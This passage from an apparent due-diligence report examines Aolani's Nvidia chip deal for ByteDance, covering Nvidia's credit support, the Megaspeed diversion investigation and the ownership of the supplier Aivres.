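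To protect itself, Macquarie, the Australian bank behind the loan, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report suspicious configurations, according to Faisal. Macquarie can also demand early repayment of its loans linked to the ByteDance work, now $332 million, if export controls force that work to end, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026). Nscale would then have to repay the loans just as it lost the rental income. Under the November 2026 rule, Nscale needs a US licence to keep serving ByteDance. Nscale says it has enough cash to operate and could find other customers if necessary.

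Nscale is better placed to survive this than Aolani would be with 36,000 chips rented to one tenant. Its largest customer's share of revenue fell to 52% in the first half of 2026, and it expects the share to drop below 20% for the year as work for Microsoft and Anthropic grows. But growth has brought heavy losses of $1.02 billion in those six months, on revenue of $140.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Nscale also had no committed financing for contracts with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion. A signed contract with a famous tenant helps a neocloud raise money, but anyone checking the numbers still has to find out whether it has raised it.

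### Nvidia's credit support for Aolani

Aolani's September 2026 agreement with Nvidia includes what Aolani calls a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". Nvidia uses the same model with several young cloud companies. It sells them hardware at its normal price and takes a share of the rent from the chips it supports. In return, it provides financial guarantees that make lenders more willing to lend, according to *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026). Chen says Nvidia also wants to depend less on the few giant cloud companies that buy most of its chips.

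In some deals, Nvidia agrees to buy part of a site's capacity and shares in the revenue only above a set threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026). Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Nvidia has also promised to pay some landlords if their tenants default.

Aolani hasn't said which of these it received, how much Nvidia guaranteed or what share of the rent Nvidia will take. The wording of its announcement doesn't help, because TelecomTV's *Zankore expands Southeast Asia’s AI compute infrastructure with NVIDIA* has nearly the same sentence about Zankore. Other companies have disclosed more. Converge Digest lists a six-year term for Sharon AI and separate credit facilities of up to $500 million and $200 million. Firmus expects $25 billion to $30 billion from committed customers over the first six years, according to CRN Asia's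 *NVIDIA and Firmus partner on AI infrastructure for Batam data center*.

Nvidia's share raises the rent a cluster needs to break even. If Nvidia took 10% of all rent, for example, a cluster that needed $3.00 per chip-hour would need about $3.33. A lower interest rate could offset part of that. At 7% instead of 10%, the four-year loan in the earlier example would cost about 14 cents less per chip-hour, which is under half of the roughly 33 cents Nvidia would take. The guarantee would be worth more to a company that couldn't borrow without it.

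The support probably doesn't explain who was paying in March, because Aolani announced it six months later and it was for 22,000 newer chips. Nvidia may have helped with the earlier order in some other way, but no source reports that it did.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing, because a supplier uses its financial strength to create demand for its own products. The supplier counts the sale as revenue straight away but keeps some of the risk that the customer can't pay. By July 2026 Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, according to Parekh, who was relaying a count by The Information. The Information's article, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, compares Nvidia to a central bank for neoclouds. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as its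 guarantees came due. Investors were already nervous in October 2026, when shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds fell 15% to 20% in a week.

Nvidia replies that the demand is real and that young cloud companies struggle to raise money despite it. It also points to its new financing platforms with investment firms such as BlackRock and KKR, which will judge each project independently. Nvidia may support up to 25% of a project on those platforms, based on what the chips will be worth later. This answer is fair for the platforms, since outside investors would carry most of the risk. It is less convincing for guarantees to small neoclouds, where lenders may be relying on Nvidia's credit because they doubt the borrower's.

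Nvidia also argues that a chip can always go to another customer. That argument is strong if one tenant fails, but weaker if an export rule forces many Chinese tenants out of Southeast Asian data centres at once, because their landlords would all be competing for replacements.

A lender to Aolani should therefore read the guarantee itself for conditions before relying on it. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), from the small outlet Technopolis News, reports that Nvidia's guarantee for an OpenAI campus takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way. Aolani's lender most needs to know whether Nvidia would still pay if a tenant left because of export controls, and whether the guarantee covers chips rented to Chinese companies at all.

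## How Nvidia's systems reach a provider such as Aolani

Nvidia says it vets every cloud company that receives its chips, even when a server maker sells them. This general assurance about its partners is the closest thing to an outside endorsement of Aolani in the March 2026 reports. But the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed also had Nvidia's approval, and US prosecutors now allege that three men diverted Nvidia servers to China partly on Megaspeed's behalf.

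### From order to running rack

An order of this size begins with allocation. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia decides how many chips each customer will get and when. The server maker then buys the main parts. For an ordinary server, these are chips already mounted on a board, while for a GB200 NVL72 they are mostly computing trays, 18 to a rack with four chips on each, plus the switches that link them. An order for 500 racks contains 9,000 trays.

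The server maker adds power supplies, cooling and cabling, and tests the rack before shipping it. Nvidia certifies types of machine rather than individual units. According to Nvidia, a server design has to pass thermal, mechanical, power and signal tests before its maker can submit it for certification, which then covers performance, security and remote management. A buyer can tell from the certification that the machine works, but not whether anyone may export it. Nvidia's list of certified makers includes companies based in China, such as Nettrix of Beijing.

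The cloud company installs the racks in a data centre that it owns or rents. If something breaks, the company calls the server maker, because Nvidia leaves hardware support for certified systems to their manufacturers.

The table shows who normally owns the hardware and who checks whom along the way. Aolani's own contracts are private and may differ.

| Step | Owner of the hardware | Who checks whom | What Nvidia can see |
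|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Nvidia | Nvidia checks the cloud company | The customer's name and the size of its request |
| Sale of parts | Server maker, once the sale is complete | Nvidia checks the server maker | How many chips it sold to that maker |
| Building and testing | Server maker | Nvidia certifies the design | The design, but not every finished machine |
| Sale to the cloud company | Cloud company, from the moment the contract names | Server maker checks the buyer, the address and the intended use | What the server maker reports |
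| Installation | Cloud company | Landlord checks its tenant | What the cloud company reports, or what Nvidia's staff find on a visit |
| Renting out | Cloud company | Cloud company checks its customers | Little, unless a contract or Nvidia's newer chip-tracking tool provides more |

Aolani might take ownership of the racks at the factory, at the port or only after they pass a test on site. A lender should check the purchase contract for when this happens, because Aivres owns the racks until then, even if Aolani has paid for them.

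Some sales involve additional companies, such as distributors, which Nvidia's *Become a Partner* describes as intermediaries that supply firms that integrate or resell its products. Nvidia has to trust each additional reseller about who the next buyer is.

### The Nvidia Cloud Partner programme

An Nvidia Cloud Partner is a cloud company that Nvidia has approved to offer services on its chips. These partners belong to a larger network that also includes distributors and server makers. In an undated brochure, Nvidia describes the network as "multi-tiered", with benefits and requirements that depend on a partner's type, level and areas of expertise.

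Nvidia says its partners receive design guidelines, training and technical support. They may also gain customers, because start-ups in two of Nvidia's other programmes can ask them for free computing credits. Tom's Hardware calls Aolani a "Tier-1" partner and says such partners get priority access to the newest chips. Priority access is probably the most valuable benefit for a neocloud, which can charge the highest rents while a new chip is still scarce.

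Nvidia's published requirements are mainly technical. The March 2026 edition covers computing, storage, networking, security and telemetry (automatic reports from machines on how they are running). It also lists the service levels a partner should meet before Nvidia will consider "offtake" (renting the partner's capacity for its own use).

One of these requirements is that partners deliver telemetry within 120 seconds and tell Nvidia about maintenance and any incident that affects service. In a later edition, Nvidia explains that the document mainly sets requirements for partners that supply computing capacity to Nvidia itself, and otherwise serves the industry as a reference. Aolani would therefore owe Nvidia such data on a ByteDance cluster only if a contract required it. Even then, data about temperatures and faults would not reveal what ByteDance was training.

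Aolani says it has been an Nvidia partner since 2023. Its "Tier-1" label is hard to compare with other companies' labels. For example, GMI Cloud calls itself a "Reference Platform Cloud Partner" and says the designation is for infrastructure that meets Nvidia's highest standards. Anyone checking this could ask Aolani for the partner agreement and look for its date, level and the countries it covers.

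Nvidia grants partner status for its own commercial purposes. The status is not an export licence, which only BIS can issue, and it doesn't guarantee that Nvidia is willing to sell to the company. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Megaspeed was still an official Cloud Partner 17 months later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

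### What Nvidia says it checks

In March 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company's "field operations, finance, and compliance teams" evaluate and clear all cloud partners before they can receive its products, "directly or through an OEM". By that account, Aolani could not have avoided the check by buying from Aivres.

Judging by the teams' names, finance presumably checks whether the company can pay, field operations whether it has somewhere to put the machines, and compliance whether its owners and plans raise export problems. The statement doesn't confirm this or say how often Nvidia repeats the check, how many companies fail, or whether it covers the cloud company's own customers. Nvidia could have cleared Aolani in 2023 without considering a lease of 36,000 chips to ByteDance.

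Nvidia turns some buyers away. After US prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, Nvidia told CRN that its due diligence "works well". The would-be smugglers had failed the check and "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That claim covers only GPUs supplied by Nvidia itself. A buyer that Nvidia refuses can still approach a server maker or a reseller, perhaps under another name.

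### Megaspeed: the record so far

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit that the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created in Singapore, according to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a Tom's Hardware summary of an October 2025 New York Times investigation. Megaspeed bought Nvidia hardware through Aivres, which was also to supply Aolani, rather than directly from Nvidia, and sent it to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. It reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years.

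Singapore and the US have both investigated Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) gave the government's account on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. Four days later, the US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement, which Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes.

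| Date | Event | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia approves Megaspeed within four days of its founding | Bloomberg |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | US government |
| Late 2024 | US inspectors find Nvidia servers still in their crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre | New York Times |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own investigation | Singapore government |
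| Late February 2025 | A US server maker puts a compliance hold on Megaspeed | US prosecutors |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US government |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out a voluntary check at Megaspeed on goods already shipped | Singapore government |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US government |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia | Malaysian trade records, via Bloomberg |
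| 16 November 2026 | The US confirms a criminal investigation | US government |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors charge three men over diversion, partly on Megaspeed's behalf | US government |

No authority or court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. Singapore's police are still investigating whether servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia then went elsewhere. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence over the declarations about the servers, but judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company.

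Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously", has cooperated with the US authorities and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips.

#### How the Commerce inquiry moved to the Justice Department

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a New York Times report of 9 November 2026 that Commerce had stopped its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents running it. Teter wrote in August 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the emails broke procedure and might weaken any prosecution. Commerce later paused its work at the request of the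 Justice Department, which now runs the criminal investigation.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of this account comes from unnamed officials. According to the account, Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to, which is common when a criminal case begins. The headline implies instead that Nvidia's lawyer stopped the inquiry. The emails may have contributed to the pause, but the order of events doesn't establish that.

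The joint statement confirmed that Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity". The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports. Nvidia did not immediately respond to an out-of-hours request for comment on the statement, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

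#### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

On 28 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Even if the report is right, it does not by itself establish that Megaspeed bought the chips or sent them there. Serial numbers could settle the matter, because investigators could use them to trace each chip from Nvidia to the server maker and on to the first buyer.

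Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

#### The charges of December 2026

The new indictment adds the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao to a case prosecutors brought in March against people connected with an American server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang as the other two defendants. The Associated Press identified Liaw's former employer as Super Micro Computer. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant.

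According to Inquisitr, prosecutors allege that after the server maker put Megaspeed on hold, a broker told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked the broker to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through a Japanese company, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Prosecutors also allege that Shao financed purchases and used his own companies to hide who the customers were, including a Chinese conglomerate with military ties.

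The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors also describe "dummy" servers, non-working replicas used during US inspections after the real servers had gone to China.

The broker has pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. Super Micro said in March that it was cooperating with the US investigation and that the defendants had acted against its policies. Singapore's government complains that the company has given its police only limited cooperation.

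In the March indictment, prosecutors valued the diverted servers at at least about $2.5 billion. The Journal published nearly the same estimate for Aolani's hardware that month, but no source connects the two.

### Where the checks on Megaspeed fell short

Some weaknesses in Nvidia's approval process are clear whatever the courts decide. Nvidia approved Megaspeed when the company was four days old. A company that new has no accounts, customers or machines, so Nvidia could assess its founders, money and plan, but not its conduct. Talks may have begun before Megaspeed was registered, but it still would have had no track record. Aolani was also very new when Nvidia approved it, so the date of Nvidia's most recent review is more useful than the date of the first.

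Nvidia also struggled to count the chips it had not sold directly. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia gave US officials a figure for the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. That gap is larger than the whole ByteDance cluster. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to a server maker, but it depends on the maker's records to learn who bought the machines. Aolani's racks were also to come through a server maker, Aivres, so a lender should get the sales records from Aivres as well as from Nvidia.

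Later checks did not settle where the chips were. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in its place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia had told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a lease in a subsidiary's name. A useful inspection report would prevent such doubt by listing the address, the date and the serial numbers.

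The imports of November 2025 are the hardest to reconcile with Nvidia's account. Nvidia says its ban has stayed in place since June 2025, except that Commerce has let it send parts and replacement components. The 17,544 chips would fill about 243 racks and were worth about $787 million, which is far too much to be spare parts. Megaspeed had reportedly stopped ordering by July, so these may have been late deliveries on older orders. A server maker might also have owned the chips before the ban, in which case Nvidia could have asked it not to ship them but could not have withheld them itself.

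Nvidia's explanations of the ban are also hard to reconcile. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. In the summer of 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity. Nvidia may have had several reasons, and it may have gone further than the government asked. But a lender couldn't tell from these statements what would make Nvidia drop a partner.

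If prosecutors are right, the server maker's compliance department put Megaspeed on hold about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to it. But an insider could allegedly get around the hold by placing the order under another company's name. The hold also didn't warn anyone else, because companies rarely publish such decisions. Checkers should therefore ask Aolani whether any supplier, bank or landlord has ever refused it or suspended its account. They should also compare the name on each order with the name on the payment.

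Official lists would not have helped much. Megaspeed was not on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), although Commerce had been investigating it since 2024. ChinaTechNews reported that the US did blacklist the company, so anyone dealing with it should check the current list.

A visit to Megaspeed's offices would have raised questions earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, New York Times reporters found two employees in its Singapore office who did not know what the company did, and a tiny shopfront in Malaysia with no engineers. They also traced its ownership through shell companies run from Shanghai. Nvidia maintained that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and that the company had no Chinese shareholders. Both accounts could be literally true if the registered shareholders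 were offshore companies, so anyone checking a customer needs to know who controls it as well as who its registered shareholders are.

Nvidia also has mixed incentives, because it loses a sale whenever it rejects a customer. It has since agreed to share revenue with Aolani and provide credit support, which gives it more reason to watch Aolani's finances but also more to lose by cutting Aolani off. There may have been a conflict of interest in Megaspeed's case too. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but nobody has published a finding that the relationship affected the vetting.

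In Nvidia's defence, it stopped selling to its largest customer in Southeast Asia well before the US publicly confirmed an investigation. Its checks may also have stopped other buyers unknown to outsiders. Nvidia's approval is still some evidence in a company's favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Nvidia turns down companies that would have diverted chips, which the available figures don't show.

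### How far the comparison with Aolani goes

Aolani and Megaspeed are alike in their age and their early approval by Nvidia. Both also put hardware in Malaysia and reportedly turned to Aivres for it. The shared location proves little, because Malaysia has land and electricity for data centres.

Nothing in the Megaspeed case is evidence that Aolani has diverted chips, and none of the US or Singapore statements mentions Aolani. Prosecutors allege that men hid the real buyer and moved servers to China, but ByteDance planned to use the Malaysian servers remotely, so Aolani would have no need to move them or hide where they are.

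Comparing how long servers stay crated would be more useful than comparing the companies' histories. New racks can stay crated for weeks if the building's power or cooling is late, so finding some on one visit means little. If they are still crated months later, while the company keeps ordering more, the delay would need explaining. Aolani's racks should be running and drawing power soon after delivery, and its landlord can confirm whether they are.

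Aolani and Megaspeed share a supplier, Aivres, and this is a more direct reason for caution. If Aivres sold Megaspeed the machines that investigators are now trying to trace, a lender to Aolani needs to know what Aivres asked Megaspeed before each sale, and whether it has asked Aolani anything beyond that.

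## Checking the supplier: Aivres and its ties to Inspur

Aivres began as the American sales arm of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. In March 2023 the US put Inspur's parent company, Inspur Group, on the Entity List. Aivres is not on the list. It does not disclose its owners, and press reports disagree about how much of it Inspur still owns.

Both a compliance officer and a lender need to know about Aivres's ties to Inspur. If Aivres was buying chips on Inspur's behalf, Nvidia's sale to Aivres might have broken the rules, whatever Aolani later did with the machines. And if the US cut Aivres off from Nvidia's chips halfway through a $2.5 billion order, Aolani could have only half its cluster and still have to repay a loan.

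### What Aivres makes and how it stands with Nvidia

Aivres builds eight-chip servers and NVL72 racks. It also sells AI servers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation published on 6 September 2026.

Nvidia lists Aivres as an "elite" computing partner, its highest level, according to ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). In May 2026 Nvidia also named Aivres among more than 20 companies mass-producing servers for its next generation of AI technology. By then the Wall Street Journal had published two articles about Aivres's sales to companies that serve Chinese customers, so the publicity had not ended Nvidia's relationship with Aivres.

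### How Inspur's American arm became Aivres

Soon after BIS listed Inspur Group, the sign on the company's Silicon Valley office changed from Inspur to Aivres. The same staff kept working there, according to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror, which also summarised the New York Times investigation.

Changing a company's name does not change its owners or legal duties, and the change is easy to trace because California keeps a dated record of it. Aivres most likely dropped the Inspur name because Inspur was on the Entity List. Banks and customers use software that searches for names on the list, and the Inspur name would have triggered an alert at every sale, even though the American arm was not listed.

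In its half-year report of August 2023, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's publicly traded server business, called its wholly owned American distribution unit Aivres Systems Inc., according to Asia Times. An earlier filing had called the unit Inspur Systems. The annual report for 2023, published in April 2024, mentioned neither Aivres nor any American operations.

So at some point in those months, Inspur Electronic either gave up Aivres or stopped reporting it. Asia Times quotes a columnist on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney who says Aivres became a "sister company", which would normally mean that both now have the same owner, presumably Inspur Group, the company on the Entity List. But the columnist was trying to reassure Inspur Electronic's shareholders that sanctions on Aivres wouldn't hurt them, and the quoted passage cites no filing. Inspur Electronic's shares fell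 3.8% on the first trading day after the New York Times article.

Politics may have influenced the timing. In December 2023, four months before the annual report appeared, the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged BIS to trace who owned the companies it had sanctioned. An ordinary business reason is also possible, because the listing had made it harder for any Inspur company to sell American technology.

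A Chinese public company normally reports the sale of a significant subsidiary, including the buyer and the price. A checker who reads Chinese could search Inspur Electronic's 2023 and 2024 reports, under both the old name and the new one, for subsidiaries that left the group and for business with "related parties". If Inspur Electronic sold Aivres, the buyer's name would probably be better evidence of who owns it now than any of the press reports.

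### Who owns Aivres now

Like the newspapers before it, CBS News looked into Aivres in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November. The table compares the main accounts.

| Account | Claim about ownership | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic, August 2023 | Wholly owned by Inspur Electronic | Its own half-year report |
| Wall Street Journal, November 2025 | Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur | Not given in the retellings |
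| New York Times, September 2026 | Inspur's American subsidiary | Corporate documents, site visits and interviews |
| CBS News, November 2026 | Inspur is the parent company | Corporate filings and court records |
| Chinese commentators, 2026 | China Greatwall controls all of it | None |

The Journal's wording is the most exact. It describes the one-third stake as a holding in Aivres's parent company, according to Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, which summarises and partly quotes the Journal's article. PC Gamer does the same. Asia Times shortened this to a 33% stake in Aivres itself. The share is the same if the parent owns all of Aivres, but the shorter version leaves out the parent, whose name, country and other shareholders a checker would need to know.

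The New York Times' description of Aivres as a "subsidiary" of Inspur is hard to reconcile with a one-third stake, because a subsidiary is normally a company that another one controls, usually with more than half of the votes. Inspur could have control in another way, such as through the right to choose directors or through allies among the other shareholders. The stake may have changed between the two reports, or the Times may have been describing where Aivres came from. CBS agrees with the Times but also used its findings, so it is not a fully independent check.

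None of these accounts identifies the owners of the other two-thirds. This is the largest gap in the public evidence on Aivres, and it could have legal consequences because the Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of all companies on the Entity List. A second listed company would need to own only about 17% of the parent to bring the total to the rule's 50% threshold.

Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators, citing no official announcement, say China Greatwall Technology Group, a company owned by the central government, now fully controls Aivres. Nobody has produced evidence for this. China Greatwall is not on the Entity List, so the claim is convenient for anyone who wants to keep trading with Aivres. China Greatwall is publicly traded, and a purchase of this size should appear in its filings. Until someone finds it there, a compliance file should record the claim as a rumour.

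An outsider probably can't settle the question from American records. California's company filings name directors and officers but not shareholders, and Aivres does not disclose its ownership structure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Aolani and its lenders can make disclosure a condition of the order. They should ask for the shareholder register of Aivres and of every company above it, and for any shareholder voting agreements. They should also ask whether Aivres depends on Inspur for designs, factories or staff, because a company can still control a supplier after selling most of its shares in it.

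### The two companies in the CBS report

Aivres is one of the two Chinese-owned companies in the CBS headline. The other is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. CBS went through dozens of corporate filings and commissioned C4ADS, a Washington research group that looks for sanctions evasion in public data, to examine ownership records.

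Aivres and Yuxing are easy to confuse. The chief executive with a degree from a Chinese military college, mentioned near the top of several summaries, is Cong Yu of Yuxing, who has no reported connection to Aivres. CBS found that Aivres used to be called Inspur, the name of its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the blacklisting.

RiCloud has no reported role in the Aolani deal, but its case is further evidence of how Nvidia vets its partners. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It later agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about what checks it had made. A lender to Aolani shouldn't assume that Nvidia looked closely at Aivres's ownership either.

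### Whether Aivres is on the Entity List

Some web pages say that the US added Aivres to the Entity List in March 2025. They are wrong. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), names six subsidiaries of Inspur Group:

- Inspur Electronic Information Industry
- Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry
- Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong)
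- Inspur (HK) Electronics
- Inspur Software
- Inspur Taiwan

BIS also listed eight other names for Inspur Electronic, Aivres's former owner. They include IEIT Systems but not Aivres. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* counted five subsidiaries in China and one in Taiwan, which excludes Aivres, a California company. CBS found that Aivres was still not on the list in November 2026.

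The mistake may have come from descriptions of the six subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported that some of them had helped get around the 2023 sanctions on their parent. Newspapers later described Aivres similarly, so a careless reader or a summarizing program could easily have added it to the list.

BIS listed the six for helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire American products for Chinese government or military projects. Its policy is to refuse any licence to supply them. The notice shows that BIS waited two years after the first listing to name the businesses that did much of Inspur's work. Reuters reported that chip companies were unsure after the first listing whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries. Aivres disappeared from Inspur Electronic's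 accounts almost a year before BIS listed Inspur Electronic.

Aivres's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence in its favour. BIS's notice cites a law that authorises a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is an American company, so the list may not apply to it. BIS can instead issue a denial order barring an American company from taking part in exports. A checker should therefore also search the list of denied persons.

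The absence doesn't permit Aivres to buy restricted products for Inspur either, because US law forbids any company to do so for a blacklisted one, as Eastern Mirror explains. So a checker has to find out who ordered and paid for the machines as well as who owns the seller. DIGITIMES's *Megaspeed內部簽核紀錄揭露 涉及阿里巴巴子公司、浪潮集團* (December 2026) reported that internal approval records from Megaspeed show a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba obtaining high-end Nvidia chips. Its headline also links Inspur Group to the records. If the records showed Inspur itself arranging Megaspeed's purchases, that would be more serious for Aivres than a one-third shareholding.

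### What the New York Times found in trade records

The New York Times reported that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology from the US to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was for computers with Blackwell chips. The figures come from trade records that the newspaper analysed with ImportGenius, a company that collects shipping data.

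The reporters also read corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. This evidence makes the investigation much stronger than a report that relies on unnamed people alone. Shipping records show what a seller declared and where it sent the goods, but they show little about who used the machines afterwards. The Times needed the contracts, visits and interviews to learn that.

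According to ChinaTechNews, the analysis found that Aivres had supplied servers to two "Malaysian companies", Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. Both are Singapore companies with hardware in Malaysia, so the description is imprecise, but it may mean that the shipping records list Malaysian subsidiaries. If so, they could show the legal name of the Aolani company that takes delivery, which isn't in Aolani's press releases.

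The finding supports the Journal's claim that Aivres supplies Aolani, but it does not show that the 36,000 chips had arrived. That order reportedly cost $2.5 billion, more than 80% of the roughly $3 billion in Blackwell machines that Aivres sent to the whole region. Megaspeed imported $787 million in Blackwell chips in November 2025 alone, and an Indonesian company bought about $100 million of them from Aivres. If Aivres also supplied Megaspeed's November chips, only about $2.1 billion is left for all other customers, including Aolani, which is less than the ByteDance order. Aolani also had only about $100 million in hardware running in March. Most of the ByteDance order had therefore probably not left the US by the end of February.

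Judging by the figures, Aivres could have handled the order. At the $5 million per rack implied by the March reports, $3 billion would pay for about 600 racks, and Aolani was to receive 500. Some of the $3 billion may have been for smaller servers, but Aivres had shipped Blackwell hardware on that scale before.

Megaspeed seems to have been a far bigger customer of Aivres than Aolani is. Its reported $4.8 billion of Nvidia purchases could account for most of Aivres's exports to the region, although the periods don't match exactly and Aivres may not have supplied all of the chips. That business is now largely closed to Aivres. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A lender should ask how Aivres is coping with the loss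 before letting Aolani pay it a large deposit.

### Whether the machines went on to China

Summaries of the New York Times investigation differ on where the Blackwell machines ended up. Eastern Mirror reported that Aivres sent them to Southeast Asia, "from where they were diverted to China". Asia Times reported that they served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. If Eastern Mirror is right, someone probably smuggled the machines into China. Asia Times' version is compatible with Chinese customers using them remotely, as ByteDance planned to do in Malaysia.

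The more detailed summaries support Asia Times. Liberty Times says the trade data showed equipment going to data centres and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which rent computing power to Chinese firms. A commentary in the Taiwanese outlet udn Global also mentions Chinese companies using computing services across borders. Even Eastern Mirror, in a passage that seems to follow the original closely, describes a global network that supplies China's AI industry with computing power. Such a network could do this through remote access alone.

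Part of the confusion may come from a second supply route in the same investigation, which did bring servers into China. The Chinese company Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months, and more than 1,500 of them were priced like high-end AI equipment. Chinese universities, some of which do defence research, sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. In November 2025, Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell computing equipment to part of a state-owned Chinese bank.

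Maginfra has no formal connection to Inspur, but it has state backing and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. William George, ImportGenius's head of research, told the Times that it was hard not to see signs of a state-backed network for evading export controls. This is a serious suspicion about the people and companies around Inspur, but it is weaker as evidence against Aivres, because Liberty Times describes Maginfra as a separate route and does not trace its servers to Aivres. Matching the serial numbers of Maginfra's imports against Aivres's sales records would show whether Aivres had sold any of those servers.

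### The Jakarta cluster

In November 2025, the Journal traced one of Aivres's sales from start to finish. Besides building and shipping the machines, Aivres found the customer who would use them.

In mid-2024 Aivres negotiated the sale of 32 GB200 racks to the cloud division of Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company owned jointly by Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. The racks held 2,304 Blackwell chips and cost about $100 million. According to the Journal's sources, Indosat would not buy them without a customer, so Aivres found one, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health.

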